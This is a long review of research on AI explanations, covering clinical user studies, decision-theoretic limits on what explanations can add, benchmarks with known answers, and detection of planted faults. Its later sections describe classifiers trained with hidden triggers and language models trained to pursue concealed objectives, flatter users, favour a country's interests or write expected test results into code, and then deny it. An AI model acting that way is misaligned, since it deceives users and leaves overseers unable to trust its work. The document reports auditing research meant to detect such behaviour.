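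Researchers cannot easily adjust for having tested the wrong participants, because experience does not affect results consistently. Among the studies Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, one found that senior physicians did better than junior ones, and another found no significant difference. In a third, the most experienced participants gained more from AI with explanations than from AI alone, while the performance of the least experienced fell most. A hospital that tested explanations only on specialists could therefore introduce ones that worsen junior doctors' decisions.

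Wrong AI suggestions can mislead specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated.

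Most experiments also end before people develop habits. A doctor who reads 50 films a day with software that is wrong 1 per cent of the time encounters a mistake about every second day. Over several months she might learn to recognise the software's weaknesses, or she might stop reading the labels because they almost never matter. A participant who sees five mistakes in one session has no time to develop either habit. The session may also not reproduce a doctor's incentives. A participant who does not know how much worse a missed pneumothorax is than a false alarm cannot decide how cautious to be.

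Time pressure could make matters worse, especially if the explanation takes effort to read. Caruso and colleagues found no significant link between time limits and the shift caused by rare targets, but they note that searches with strict deadlines may have been simpler in other respects. Having longer to look at an image is also different from having time to read an explanation and compare it with the image.

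The 3/n bound applies to new patients only if the study's cases are a fair sample of those the hospital will see. If the study used films from adults and the hospital later uses the software on children, a perfect record on adults puts no bound on mistakes about children, however many adults the study included. The same problem arises if the supplier updates the model, because the new version may make different mistakes and its explanations may fail to reveal them.

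### When experts judge the explanation

Some studies avoid part of this problem by asking experts to mark the important parts of an image in advance, or to rate the explanation after seeing it. Haufe and colleagues argue that neither is sufficient on its own, because experts can overlook important parts and treat unimportant ones as important.

An expert may reject a correct explanation when the model has learned a pattern that people do not yet know. Suppose the X-ray network had learned to detect early pneumothorax from a slight change near the diaphragm. A faithful map would highlight the diaphragm, and a panel of radiologists would mark it as wrong. If developers then chose the method the panel preferred, they would hide this new pattern.

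An expert may also accept a wrong explanation because it fits what she already believes. Haufe and colleagues describe how people who are too confident in explanations can adjust their beliefs to match an incorrect one, and then use those beliefs to judge the next. For example, radiologists who repeatedly see the shoulder highlighted may come to believe that it contains a sign of disease, even if the network only uses it to estimate the film's exposure. A later panel might then approve the maps unanimously, and adding more experts would not help because they would share the mistake.

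Haufe and colleagues extend their criticism to experiments that compare people's performance with and without explanations. Many of these found no benefit, which they take as a sign that human biases get in the way of objective evaluation. That inference is weaker. If a CT scan settles whether each patient had a pneumothorax, researchers can measure the doctors' accuracy without relying on them to judge the explanation correctly. A finding of no benefit may then mean that the explanation did not help those doctors, whose biases are part of the conditions under which it has to work.

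### More human evaluation, or less?

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call for "a step back from human evaluations" and for more rigorous tests of explanation methods themselves. They propose two requirements. First, a method must be stable but still give different explanations for clearly different cases. Then several methods with the same goal must agree about the case in question, and not merely because they would give the same explanation for any case.

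Researchers can run such tests without participants, so they can cover far more cases than any panel could read. The tests can also expose faults that a user might never notice. Schuster and Boge cite experiments in which adding a constant to the input data changed several kinds of heat map but not the network's prediction. They also cite a case in which very similar maps accompanied radically different predictions.

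Schuster and Boge argue for comparing methods because an error peculiar to one method is unlikely to appear in the others. Butler and Finelli questioned the same independence assumption for software, and it can fail here too. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients can all give importance to a suppressor variable, so a doctor who saw them agree might become more confident in a misunderstanding. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not ensure correctness. They present no new experiments and leave open how strongly passing their tests would predict that an explanation is right. Someone must also decide how similar two explanations have to be to count as consistent. Two heat maps that differ by a few pixels may still lead a doctor to different conclusions if those pixels determine whether the highlight covers the drain. Researchers would have to study doctors to find out whether this happens.

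Moshkovitz and colleagues want more human studies that measure whether explanations improve people's performance on a specific task, rather than whether people find them plausible, satisfying or even faithful. They would keep mathematical guarantees and computed metrics, but researchers would have to show that a metric predicts performance on the task before using it as a cheaper proxy. Even then, the metric would complement human studies, not replace them.

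Moshkovitz and colleagues also reject user approval as a measure of quality, and Schuster and Boge would welcome benchmarks that reflect what people need in a particular field, so the two positions differ mainly on what should come first. For a safety-critical task, it makes sense to start with tests that don't involve people, because there is little point in asking doctors to spend months testing an explanation that changes when the film gets slightly brighter. But only a study with doctors can show whether they will notice the label, understand it and overrule the software.

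User studies are also much better at ruling explanations out than at proving them safe. Suppose a supplier claims that doctors who see its explanations miss only 1 per cent of the software's mistakes. A study with 64 mistakes could not confirm this, even if the doctors caught them all. If they missed five, however, the claim would be very doubtful. With a true miss rate of 1 per cent and independent trials, five or more misses would occur in only about one in 2,000 such studies. If mistakes were also more frequent in the study than in normal use, and the doctors more attentive, the hospital would have little reason to expect better results on the ward.

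## How much could an explanation improve a given decision?

If a study finds that an explanation did not help doctors, the explanation may have been poor, or the task may have left nothing for it to improve. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Hullman, Guo and Ustun, 2025) proposes calculating the possible improvement before recruiting participants. It treats an explanation as information whose value is the improvement it brings on a stated task. A revised version (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026) appeared at ICML.

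### The decision problem

Researchers state a task precisely by describing it as a decision problem. They list the actions a person can take and the possible states of the world, score each pairing of an action and a state, and estimate the probabilities that link the available information to the state.

In an invented example, 20 out of 100 patients have a disease that only a biopsy can confirm. The penalty is 100 points for missing the disease, 10 for an unnecessary biopsy, and zero for a correct decision. Each patient has had a scan, which looks either suspicious or clear.

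| Scan | Ill | Healthy | Score if all have a biopsy | Score if none do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 18 | 12 | −120 | −1,800 |
| Clear | 2 | 68 | −680 | −200 |

The calculation uses an ideal decision-maker, who knows all the probabilities, updates them correctly and always picks the action with the best expected score. Without the scans, she has to treat everyone alike. She orders a biopsy for all 100 patients and loses 800 points, or 8 per patient. With the scans, she orders biopsies only for the 30 suspicious cases and loses 320 points, or 3.2 per patient.

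Her average scores without and with the case information are:

R(∅) = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

R(X) = Eₓ[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | x] ]

u(a, s) is the score for action a in state s, E is an average weighted by probability, and x is the information about one case. In the first formula she picks one action for everybody, and in the second she picks the best one for each scan.

### Three values

Hullman, Guo and Ustun define three quantities. The theoretical value is how much an ideal decision-maker gains from the case information. The complementary value is how much she gains from that information when she already has people's own judgements. The behavioural value is the measured effect on real people's average score.

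| Value | Formula | Biopsy example, points per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | R(X) − R(∅) | −3.2 − (−8) = 4.8 |
| Complementary | R(H, X) − R(H) | −3.2 − (−5.3) = 2.1 |
| Behavioural | B(with explanation) − B(without) | −4.1 − (−4.5) = 0.4 |

For the second row, suppose the doctors are worried about 40 patients, 17 of whom are ill, and not worried about the other 60, three of whom are ill. An ideal decision-maker who knew only this would order biopsies for the 40 and lose 530 points, or 5.3 per patient. If the doctors know nothing about the patients beyond the scans, their judgements add nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has the scans, so R(H, X) is still −3.2. For the third row, suppose doctors in a trial score −4.5 with the scan and a program's finding, and −4.1 when they also see a heat map. The map helps a little, but the doctors still lose 0.9 points per patient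 more than the ideal decision-maker.

Hullman, Guo and Ustun calculated the first two values for a real data set of house prices. Knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material reduced the ideal decision-maker's average error by 24.2 percentage points, compared with knowing only how prices are distributed. If the decision-maker already had people's price estimates, the same facts reduced the error by only 9 points, because the estimates reflected much of the same information.

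All three values depend on the scores. If the penalty for missing the disease were 1,000 points instead of 100, the ideal decision-maker would order a biopsy for everyone even after seeing the scans, because two of the 70 patients with clear scans are ill. The scans would then have a theoretical value of zero, and a study of heat maps on this task would be a poor test of them.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

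Suppose the ideal decision-maker has an X-ray film and the software's finding, and then receives a heat map that a fixed program computed from them. Given that film and finding, the program would have produced the same map whether the patient was ill or healthy, so the map cannot change the probability that the patient is ill. Because this is true in every case, the map changes neither the decision-maker's best action nor her average score. The conclusion still holds if the program also uses random numbers, as approximate SHAP does, because those numbers are unrelated to the patient's illness.

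Hullman, Guo and Ustun prove this with a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. If one signal is only a processed version of another, it cannot be more useful than the original in any decision problem. By the same argument, the software's finding adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who has the film.

The proof applies equally to faithful, unfaithful and random heat maps, so the theoretical value cannot be used to rank explanation methods. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, a post about the paper, Hullman explains that the upper limit depends on the task, so changing the method doesn't change it.

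Real doctors can still benefit, because they miss things in a film and do not always act sensibly on what they know. A map can draw a tired doctor's attention to a faint rim of air she had overlooked. Another doctor may have read the film correctly but be unsure how much weight to give the software's finding. The map lets her compare what the software apparently used with what she knows about the disease. Explanations computed in this way can therefore improve decisions only by making information easier for fallible people to use.

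Someone who knows nothing about X-rays can't make that comparison and would need a direct statement, such as the probability that the finding is correct. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post on the same work, Jessica Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such probabilities as part of explainable AI.

The proof assumes that the model is fixed and the uncertainty is about the patient, so it does not cover an auditor trying to find out how a model was trained. Two models might give the same answer to the same prompt but differ in their internal activity, so a sparse autoencoder could give the auditor information that the prompt and answer do not contain. *Pando* (2026) derives a limit on how much such internal evidence can add to a model's answers and stated reasons.

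According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), a single SHAP, gradient or counterfactual explanation of a model that uses tabular data gives a user no information about the model's decision function unless she knows something more. For example, the developer could tell her that the function is simple, or give her explanations for a whole region of similar cases.

### What the reanalyses found

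Hullman, Guo and Ustun applied their method to data from earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, participants tried to identify fake reviews. Heat maps that highlighted the ten words with the most weight in the model raised accuracy by ten percentage points, and maps that highlighted ten random words raised it by seven. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the data do not clearly show that highlighting the model's top words helped more than highlighting random ones.

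Randomly highlighted words contain no information about why the model gave its answer, so the results with random maps suggest that most of the ten-point gain had little to do with which words the model used. Any highlighting may have persuaded people to follow an AI that was much more accurate than they were. If the heat map had been compared only with no heat map, the whole gain would have looked like an effect of the explanation.

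The second reanalysis used the review sentiment data from Bansal and colleagues. The measured effect of the explanations was again near zero, as the framework would have predicted. This supports the framework only weakly, because the researchers calculated the values after the results were known. Publishing the calculated values for several tasks before running the user studies would be a stronger test.

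For the third application, an audit, the researchers trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. The auditor had to decide which kind of comments a model had been trained on, based on a prompt, the model's continuation and, in some conditions, descriptions of up to five features from a sparse autoencoder. Qwen3-14B, a language model, made the "human" decisions in place of a person. It had also written the feature descriptions, so it may use them more easily than a person would, or fail to detect their mistakes.

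The instructions to Qwen3-14B also differed between conditions. In the versions printed in the paper, only the prompt with features includes the statement that it is a "model security analyst". Any difference between its decisions could partly come from that role. The audit shows how to set up the calculation, but it is not evidence that sparse autoencoders help human auditors.

The framework can also guide the design of explanations. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests directing people's attention to information that the AI's predictions already reflect but human decisions do not. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a version of SHAP that shows how each feature affects the value a prediction adds to what people already know, rather than how it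 affects the prediction itself. In an online experiment, people who saw both this version and ordinary SHAP reduced their errors more, compared with working alone, than people who saw only ordinary SHAP or no explanation, but they also had more to look at.

### Graded by a different rule

A decision problem also has to be clear to the participants. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call a participant's decision bad only if they provided enough information to work out a good one. Participants need to know the possible actions and states, how their answers will be scored, and enough about the probabilities to judge each case.

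Suppose researchers use the scores from the biopsy example, and a participant sees a patient with a 20 per cent chance of being ill. She would lose 8 points on average by ordering a biopsy and 20 by not ordering one, so she should order it. If the researchers grade her by accuracy, they will mark this decision as wrong for the four out of five such patients who are healthy. If the AI had predicted "healthy", they might also report that she relied on it too little.

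Hullman, Kale and Hartline examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, participants faced an uncertain task with a right answer, and the study's researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven of the 39 gave participants enough information in every condition to identify the best decision, and three more did so in some conditions. Four did not report enough detail to tell.

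Seven of the 39 studies used the same scoring rule to reward participants and to analyse their answers, while 25 used different rules. Fourteen paid everyone a flat fee, which gave participants no indication of how much worse one kind of mistake was than another. Even researchers who stated the problem properly rarely compared people's performance with the best achievable performance. They treated 100 per cent accuracy as the standard, although even an ideal decision-maker would sometimes be wrong when the information left the answer uncertain.

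Hullman, Kale and Hartline accept that a properly randomised experiment can show that AI help changed people's accuracy, even if participants did not know the scoring rule. Comparisons of accuracy with and without explanations are therefore informative, and Hullman's claim in her post on decision theory that "we can't learn anything" from giving people one decision problem and evaluating them on another is too strong. But such a study cannot show that participants reasoned badly, or that they would make the same choices if they knew how heavily the scoring rule penalises a missed disease.

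The criticism also applies to the usual definition of over-reliance. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI on a rare occasion when it is wrong, the usual definition counts this as over-reliance, even though following the AI was the sensible policy. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether the person follows whichever of the two is expected to do better. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes the loss caused by following an AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by people being unable to tell good advice from bad.

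These distinctions help researchers decide what to improve. For instance, if doctors can't tell good advice from bad, training them to trust the software less will also make them reject correct findings. In safety-critical use, the hospital still has to count the AI mistakes that doctors don't catch, because a missed pneumothorax puts the patient in the same danger whether or not the doctor had a sensible policy for when to follow the software.

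### Where the calculation can fail

Researchers can score a decision only if they eventually learn the true state. In medicine, the decision itself may prevent this, because doctors often don't find out whether a patient who had no biopsy was ill. Hullman, Guo and Ustun therefore give "no biopsy" the same score, −10, for ill and healthy patients in one of their examples. A biopsy scores 0 if the patient is ill and −100 if the patient is healthy. By these scores, a doctor should order a biopsy only when more than 90 per cent sure of the disease. That would be a dangerous rule for most cancers, because a missed cancer harms the patient even if nobody records it.

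If a hospital is unsure of the scores, Hullman, Guo and Ustun suggest calculating the lowest theoretical value over a range of thresholds. A threshold is the probability of disease at which the doctor starts ordering a biopsy. But the range in their formula includes zero, where the doctor would always order a biopsy and information would have no value, so the lowest value is always zero. The hospital would have to restrict the range to thresholds that doctors might reasonably hold. In the invented biopsy example, the scan has some value for any threshold between about 3 and 60 per cent.

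The probabilities are hard to estimate when the information is an image. Every X-ray in a data set is different, so without precautions the ideal decision-maker could recognise each one and recall the answer. Hullman, Guo and Ustun avoid this by grouping similar cases. They accept a grouping only if it performs almost as well on cases held back as on those used to form the groups.

But grouping discards detail. If X-rays with and without a faint line fall in the same group, a doctor who notices the line can do better than the supposed upper limit. Hullman, Guo and Ustun acknowledge the problem and say that user studies should show participants the same simplified information. For X-rays, that would mean testing doctors on something other than the films they read at work.

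An average score can also hide rare disasters. Suppose an explanation improves 9,999 decisions out of 10,000 by one point each but causes a disaster in the remaining one that lowers its score by 5,000 points. The average still rises by about half a point. If the hospital raised the penalty for a disaster to 50,000 points, the average would instead fall by about 4 points. But a data set of 2,000 cases has an 82 per cent chance of containing no such disaster, and the measured average would then rise by one point whatever the penalty.

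The score leaves out some reasons for wanting an explanation. One reader of Hullman's blog noted that a radiologist who is responsible for her decisions may refuse to use a program whose output she cannot review, even if it is more accurate than she is. Another imagined an AI counsellor that correctly advises a student against physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, some students might enrol in protest, which a score based on regret does not account for. Hullman replied that a fuller account should cover cases where the decision problem may be wrongly specified. The paper acknowledges a similar limit for decisions such as investing in an unusual new company, where past data may be little help in predicting the outcome.

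The ideal decision-maker also has unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) shows that computation can create usable information for observers with limited computing power. A high theoretical value may therefore be unattainable for any doctor, with or without an explanation.

A low theoretical value doesn't rule out a benefit either, because people may do worse than an ideal decision-maker who has no case information. In the biopsy example, a doctor who never ordered a biopsy would lose 20 points per patient. An explanation that led her to order one for everyone would save her 12 of those points, far more than the theoretical value of 4.8. But a one-line instruction to biopsy everyone would do the same. A low theoretical value is therefore a good reason to test explanations on another task, though a high one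 only makes a user study worth running.

### Does an explanation have to let people check the answer?

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help a person and an AI together do better than either alone only to the extent that the person can use them to verify the AI's answer. In their main example, an AI says that a maze has a way out and highlights a path. Finding a path can take a long search, but anyone can follow the highlighted one and check whether it crosses a wall. An ideal reasoner would gain nothing from the path because she could solve the maze instantly, but it can save a person most of the work.

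The check may work in only one direction, because there may still be another way out even if the highlighted path crosses a wall. A small change to the question can also make the same explanation much less useful. For example, the AI might claim that one of three exits has the shortest route. Fok and Weld have not tested this case, but they expect that showing the route to that exit won't help much, because a person would still have to find the routes to the other two.

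As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanation allowed people to verify the answer in five of them, and in all five the people and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, including two by Bansal and colleagues, and in those three, showing the AI's recommendation and confidence without an explanation was also enough. This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the studies had been published. They also did not vary verifiability within one task, so the five successful tasks may have differed from the others in other ways.

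Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can also help by exposing a serious flaw, such as when a lung-cancer program highlights a mark outside the lung. They think this rarely improves results because the AI may be wrong for a reason that looks sensible, so the explanation raises no suspicion. The AI may also be right for a bad reason, and a user who notices this may reject a correct answer. Even if she avoids that mistake, she still has to solve the problem herself.

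Hullman, Guo and Ustun reply that verification is not always necessary. They argue that only a person with no relevant knowledge needs an explanation that shows directly whether the answer is right. Others can combine a less conclusive explanation with what they know. For example, a doctor who sees that the software relied on a chest drain cannot tell from this whether the patient has a pneumothorax, but she can reasonably give the finding less weight and examine the film more carefully.

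Hullman, Guo and Ustun's reply is right in principle, and Fok and Weld partly concede it when they describe verification as a spectrum. An explanation that highlights 90 per cent of the path through a maze could still save enough effort to be useful. But Hullman and colleagues support their reply with mathematical descriptions of imperfect reasoners rather than an experiment showing that partial clues help real people. In the results Fok and Weld collected, explanations that did not allow verification showed no clear advantage over simpler help.

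Verification also depends on whether the answer exists yet. If a heat map leads a doctor to an overlooked line at the edge of the lung, she can check the film herself. But when a program predicts that the lung will collapse again within a year and lists smoking and height as its reasons, she can confirm both facts and still not know whether the prediction is right. The hospital could still follow such patients for a year and compare the scores of doctors who saw the reasons with those of doctors who saw only the prediction.

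## Can tests with known answers settle whether an explanation is right?

A hospital can check a prediction by following its patients for a year, but that won't show whether a heat map correctly identified what the software used. Researchers can get around this by creating tests for which they already know the right explanation. They can generate images and decide which pixels carry the information, build a network that follows a known procedure, or train a fault into a model and see whether an explanation method exposes it. The result applies to the model they made, and applying it to one that a hospital has bought requires further argument.

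### Images with known evidence

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, generated 12 sets of 40,000 small images of T-shaped and L-shaped Tetris blocks on a noisy background. In the simplest sets, an image contains either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, and a network learns to tell the two apart. In others, the shapes move and rotate, or the right answer depends on how two shapes combine. The background is unrelated to the answer, so a correct explanation should highlight only the places where the shapes can appear.

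An image has 4,096 pixels, and in the simplest sets about 512 of them lie in the two places. Precision is the share of the 512 highest-ranked pixels that fall inside those places. If 300 do, precision is 0.59, while a random map would score about 0.125. A second measure, importance mass accuracy, is the share of the map's total importance that falls inside them. Unlike precision, it doesn't penalize a map for leaving out a place the network ignores. For example, a network might check only for the T, because an image without a T must contain an L. A correct map would then leave out the L's position, so its precision would be little more than half, but its importance mass accuracy would still be 1.

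Clark and colleagues tested 16 explanation methods, including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, on three types of network. They compared these with four baselines that ignore the network: two edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself. Popular methods often failed to do significantly better than the random numbers or the edge detectors. Explanations could also differ greatly between types of network that had learned the same task. *Feature salience* (2026), a later study that used watermarks and differences in lightness, concludes that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out rather than how much it reveals about the answer. That would help explain why methods often fail to outperform edge detectors.

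*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) turned these image sets into a prototype public benchmark. A researcher downloads the training images and a trained network, then uploads the code of an explanation method. The platform runs the code on test images the researcher has not seen, compares the resulting maps with the known answers and adds the scores to a leaderboard. Clark and colleagues planned to add a more realistic set, in which three to five artificial lesions lie on real brain scans of healthy adults and the network decides whether the lesions are rounded or irregular. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) has since used both the Tetris images and the brain scans to test a new method. That study tuned the settings of every method on separate images before scoring it, which a hospital could not do because it has no films with known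 explanations.

EXACT's known answer describes the data rather than the network. In some of the image sets, neighbouring background pixels resemble one another, so a network can use the background beside a shape to remove noise from the shape itself. Those background pixels are called suppressor variables, and a map that highlights them scores lower even if the network uses them. Clark and colleagues write that the network should ideally learn only from the shapes, but acknowledge that in practice networks use other pixels too. A high score on EXACT is therefore reassuring for a doctor who takes a highlighted area as evidence of disease, but a low score does not prove that the map misdescribes the network.

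### Networks with a known mechanism

To test whether a method describes a network accurately, researchers need a network whose inner workings they already know. They often describe these workings as a circuit, the set of parts and connections that performs a particular task.

Researchers check a proposed circuit by swapping activity between two runs of the network. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a language model that adds 17 and 25. Suppose some part of the model records whether to carry a one. Researchers replace that part's activity with its activity from the sum 30 + 47, which needs no carry. If they have found the right part, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42.

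*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) used such swaps to train networks rather than to examine them. It started with simple programs that an existing tool, Tracr, can translate directly into networks. Tracr's networks are unrealistic because most of their parameters are zero, so Gupta and colleagues trained new networks whose outputs had to change in the same way as the Tracr network's when they swapped the activity of corresponding parts. They also swapped activity in parts outside the intended circuit, and penalised the new network if its output changed. Without this penalty, the other parts came to influence the answer during training, so the intended circuit was not the real one.

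The collection contains 86 small networks. On 16 of them, Gupta and colleagues compared five methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed a method called Subnetwork Probing (p ≈ 0.0004). In an earlier comparison, the two had performed about equally well, but that comparison relied mostly on circuits people had identified by hand, which may have been incomplete.

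Mueller and colleagues included a network with a known circuit alongside four ordinary language models. In the table, the task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. For the known circuit, the score is the chance that a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5. For GPT-2, a language model whose true circuit nobody knows for certain, the score is the gap between the full model's behaviour and what the selected connections reproduce alone, averaged over circuits of many sizes.

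| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Testing each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Approximation, averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Approximation, averaged over activity | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Testing each connection exactly gave the best score on GPT-2 but a worse score than random selection on the known circuit. The approximations did well on both. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for the exact method, which is slow, and this may partly explain the difference, though the two networks also differ in other ways. Still, someone with only the GPT-2 scores would have no reason to suspect a problem. Methods have improved since then, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods was particularly effective in a competition based on the benchmark.

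A second part of MIB tests whether methods can find a particular variable, such as the one carried when adding. The correct answer is less certain here, because Mueller and colleagues only hypothesise that the models carry a one. For the language model Gemma-2, a method trained on that hypothesis produced the expected output in 35 per cent of swaps at its best layer. Either the method missed the variable or the model adds in some other way. The test also excludes all the model's wrong answers, which are the cases a safety assessor would most want explained.

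### Planted shortcuts and triggers

Developers use explanations to look for faults, so researchers can also plant a fault and test whether an explanation exposes it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate a child's age group from hand X-rays. They added a hospital's tag to the training X-rays of all the youngest children, so that a network could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. They did the same with a striped pattern and a blurred background, and repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

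To check for the fault, the researchers added the tag to films that a network had assigned to groups other than the youngest. They called the network faulty if it then moved more than 85 per cent of these films to the youngest group, and sound if it moved fewer than 10 per cent. An ideal heat map for a faulty network would highlight only the tag. On films with the tag, maps from four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to this ideal, where 1 means identical. For a sound network given the same films, the scores were still between 0.46 and 0.61. The maps partly highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it, so a highlighted tag is only weak evidence of a fault. Guided Backpropagation scored highest in both cases. All the methods performed poorly on the blur.

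An engineer who does not know about the tag may look only at films without one. For three of the four methods, the faulty and sound networks produced only weakly similar maps of such films. This difference would not help her, because she has no second network to compare with hers. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) scores explanation methods on unknown shortcuts differently and concludes, more hopefully, that some of the methods may be effective.

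Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some had been warned about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answer on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
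|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led people to reject the faulty model unless they knew what to look for, and that even then only the concept scores did. Their results are slightly more favorable to explanations than this suggests. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two the same. But the lower rating was still a noncommittal median of 3, and a company keen to release its product would probably do so anyway.

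Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested nine methods that do not need images containing the fault. They trained an image classifier to give a particular wrong answer in response to each of 12 triggers. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into the image, such as a smiling emoji that made the classifier label any image a bullfrog. Four were visual styles, such as the texture of jellybeans, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that made the classifier report a cicada. The methods generate or select images that push the classifier towards the wrong answer, in the hope that these images will resemble the trigger.

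A hundred people saw the images from each method and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. On average, people picked the right trigger no more than half the time with any single method, and no method generally worked for the visual styles. Another hundred people saw the images from all nine methods together and scored highest, though not significantly higher than those who saw only the best method's images.

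This task was easier than most real debugging because the researchers had specified which wrong answer to investigate, out of a thousand possible ones, and participants had the correct trigger in front of them. Casper and colleagues also tested 16 feature-attribution methods on images that already contained a pasted trigger. Most struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector did, as in the experiments with Tetris shapes.

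### Sparse autoencoders and simpler methods

For language models, much of the recent work has tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that split a model's internal activity into features. Researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs the original activity and by whether people or other models can label its features.

Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, show why these checks are not enough. They generated artificial activity from a known set of features and trained four types of SAE on it. Three of the four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activity but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. An SAE can therefore reproduce most of a model's internal activity using features the model does not have.

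Korznikov and colleagues then tested SAEs on activity from real models, where nobody knows the true features. They compared trained SAEs with versions in which they had set either the features' directions or their patterns of activity at random and kept them fixed.

| Test (higher is better) | Trained SAE | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| How easily the features can be labelled | 0.90 | 0.87 |
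| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's behaviour through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A good score on these tests is poor evidence that trained SAEs have learned the model's real features, though these results do not prove that they have learned nothing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a way to check the tests themselves, using artificial data with known features. The check includes SAEs with scrambled parameters and a perfect SAE built to give the true features. A trustworthy benchmark has to rank the perfect SAE above the scrambled ones.

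SAEs have also done worse than simpler methods at practical tasks. *AxBench* (2025) used 500 concepts to test both detecting whether a text contains a concept and steering, which means altering a model's internal activity so that its output contains the concept. According to *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), four baselines did better than the SAE at detection, including logistic regression (a standard statistical method) and asking a language model. At steering, both written instructions and further training of the model worked better. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features were no better than the model's individual neurons for locating a variable. On one set of science questions, swaps based on SAE features gave the expected result 70 per cent of the time, averaged over Gemma-2's layers, compared with 82 per cent for neurons.

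The comparison for steering is still unsettled. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) applies AxBench's ratings to a version of Gemma-2 and reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines after all. But a developer who wants to detect requests about poisons, and can collect examples of them, has little reason to choose an SAE over logistic regression.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* accepts the poor results but argues that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts. A developer must already have a concept in mind to use logistic regression, whereas an SAE produces features that nobody specified, which might draw attention to something unexpected. A fair test of this claim would use a model with a fault that the investigator does not know about.

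### Audits of models with hidden behaviour

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran such a test with human investigators. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective. This shows that an audit can succeed, but four teams are too few to show how often. If each team had the same independent chance of success, that chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent. The same people also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

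Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as they like. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model by Meta. Some copies flatter every user, others favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and others cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. The researchers combined two ways of instilling each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models.

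The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if another language model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
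| Automated sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
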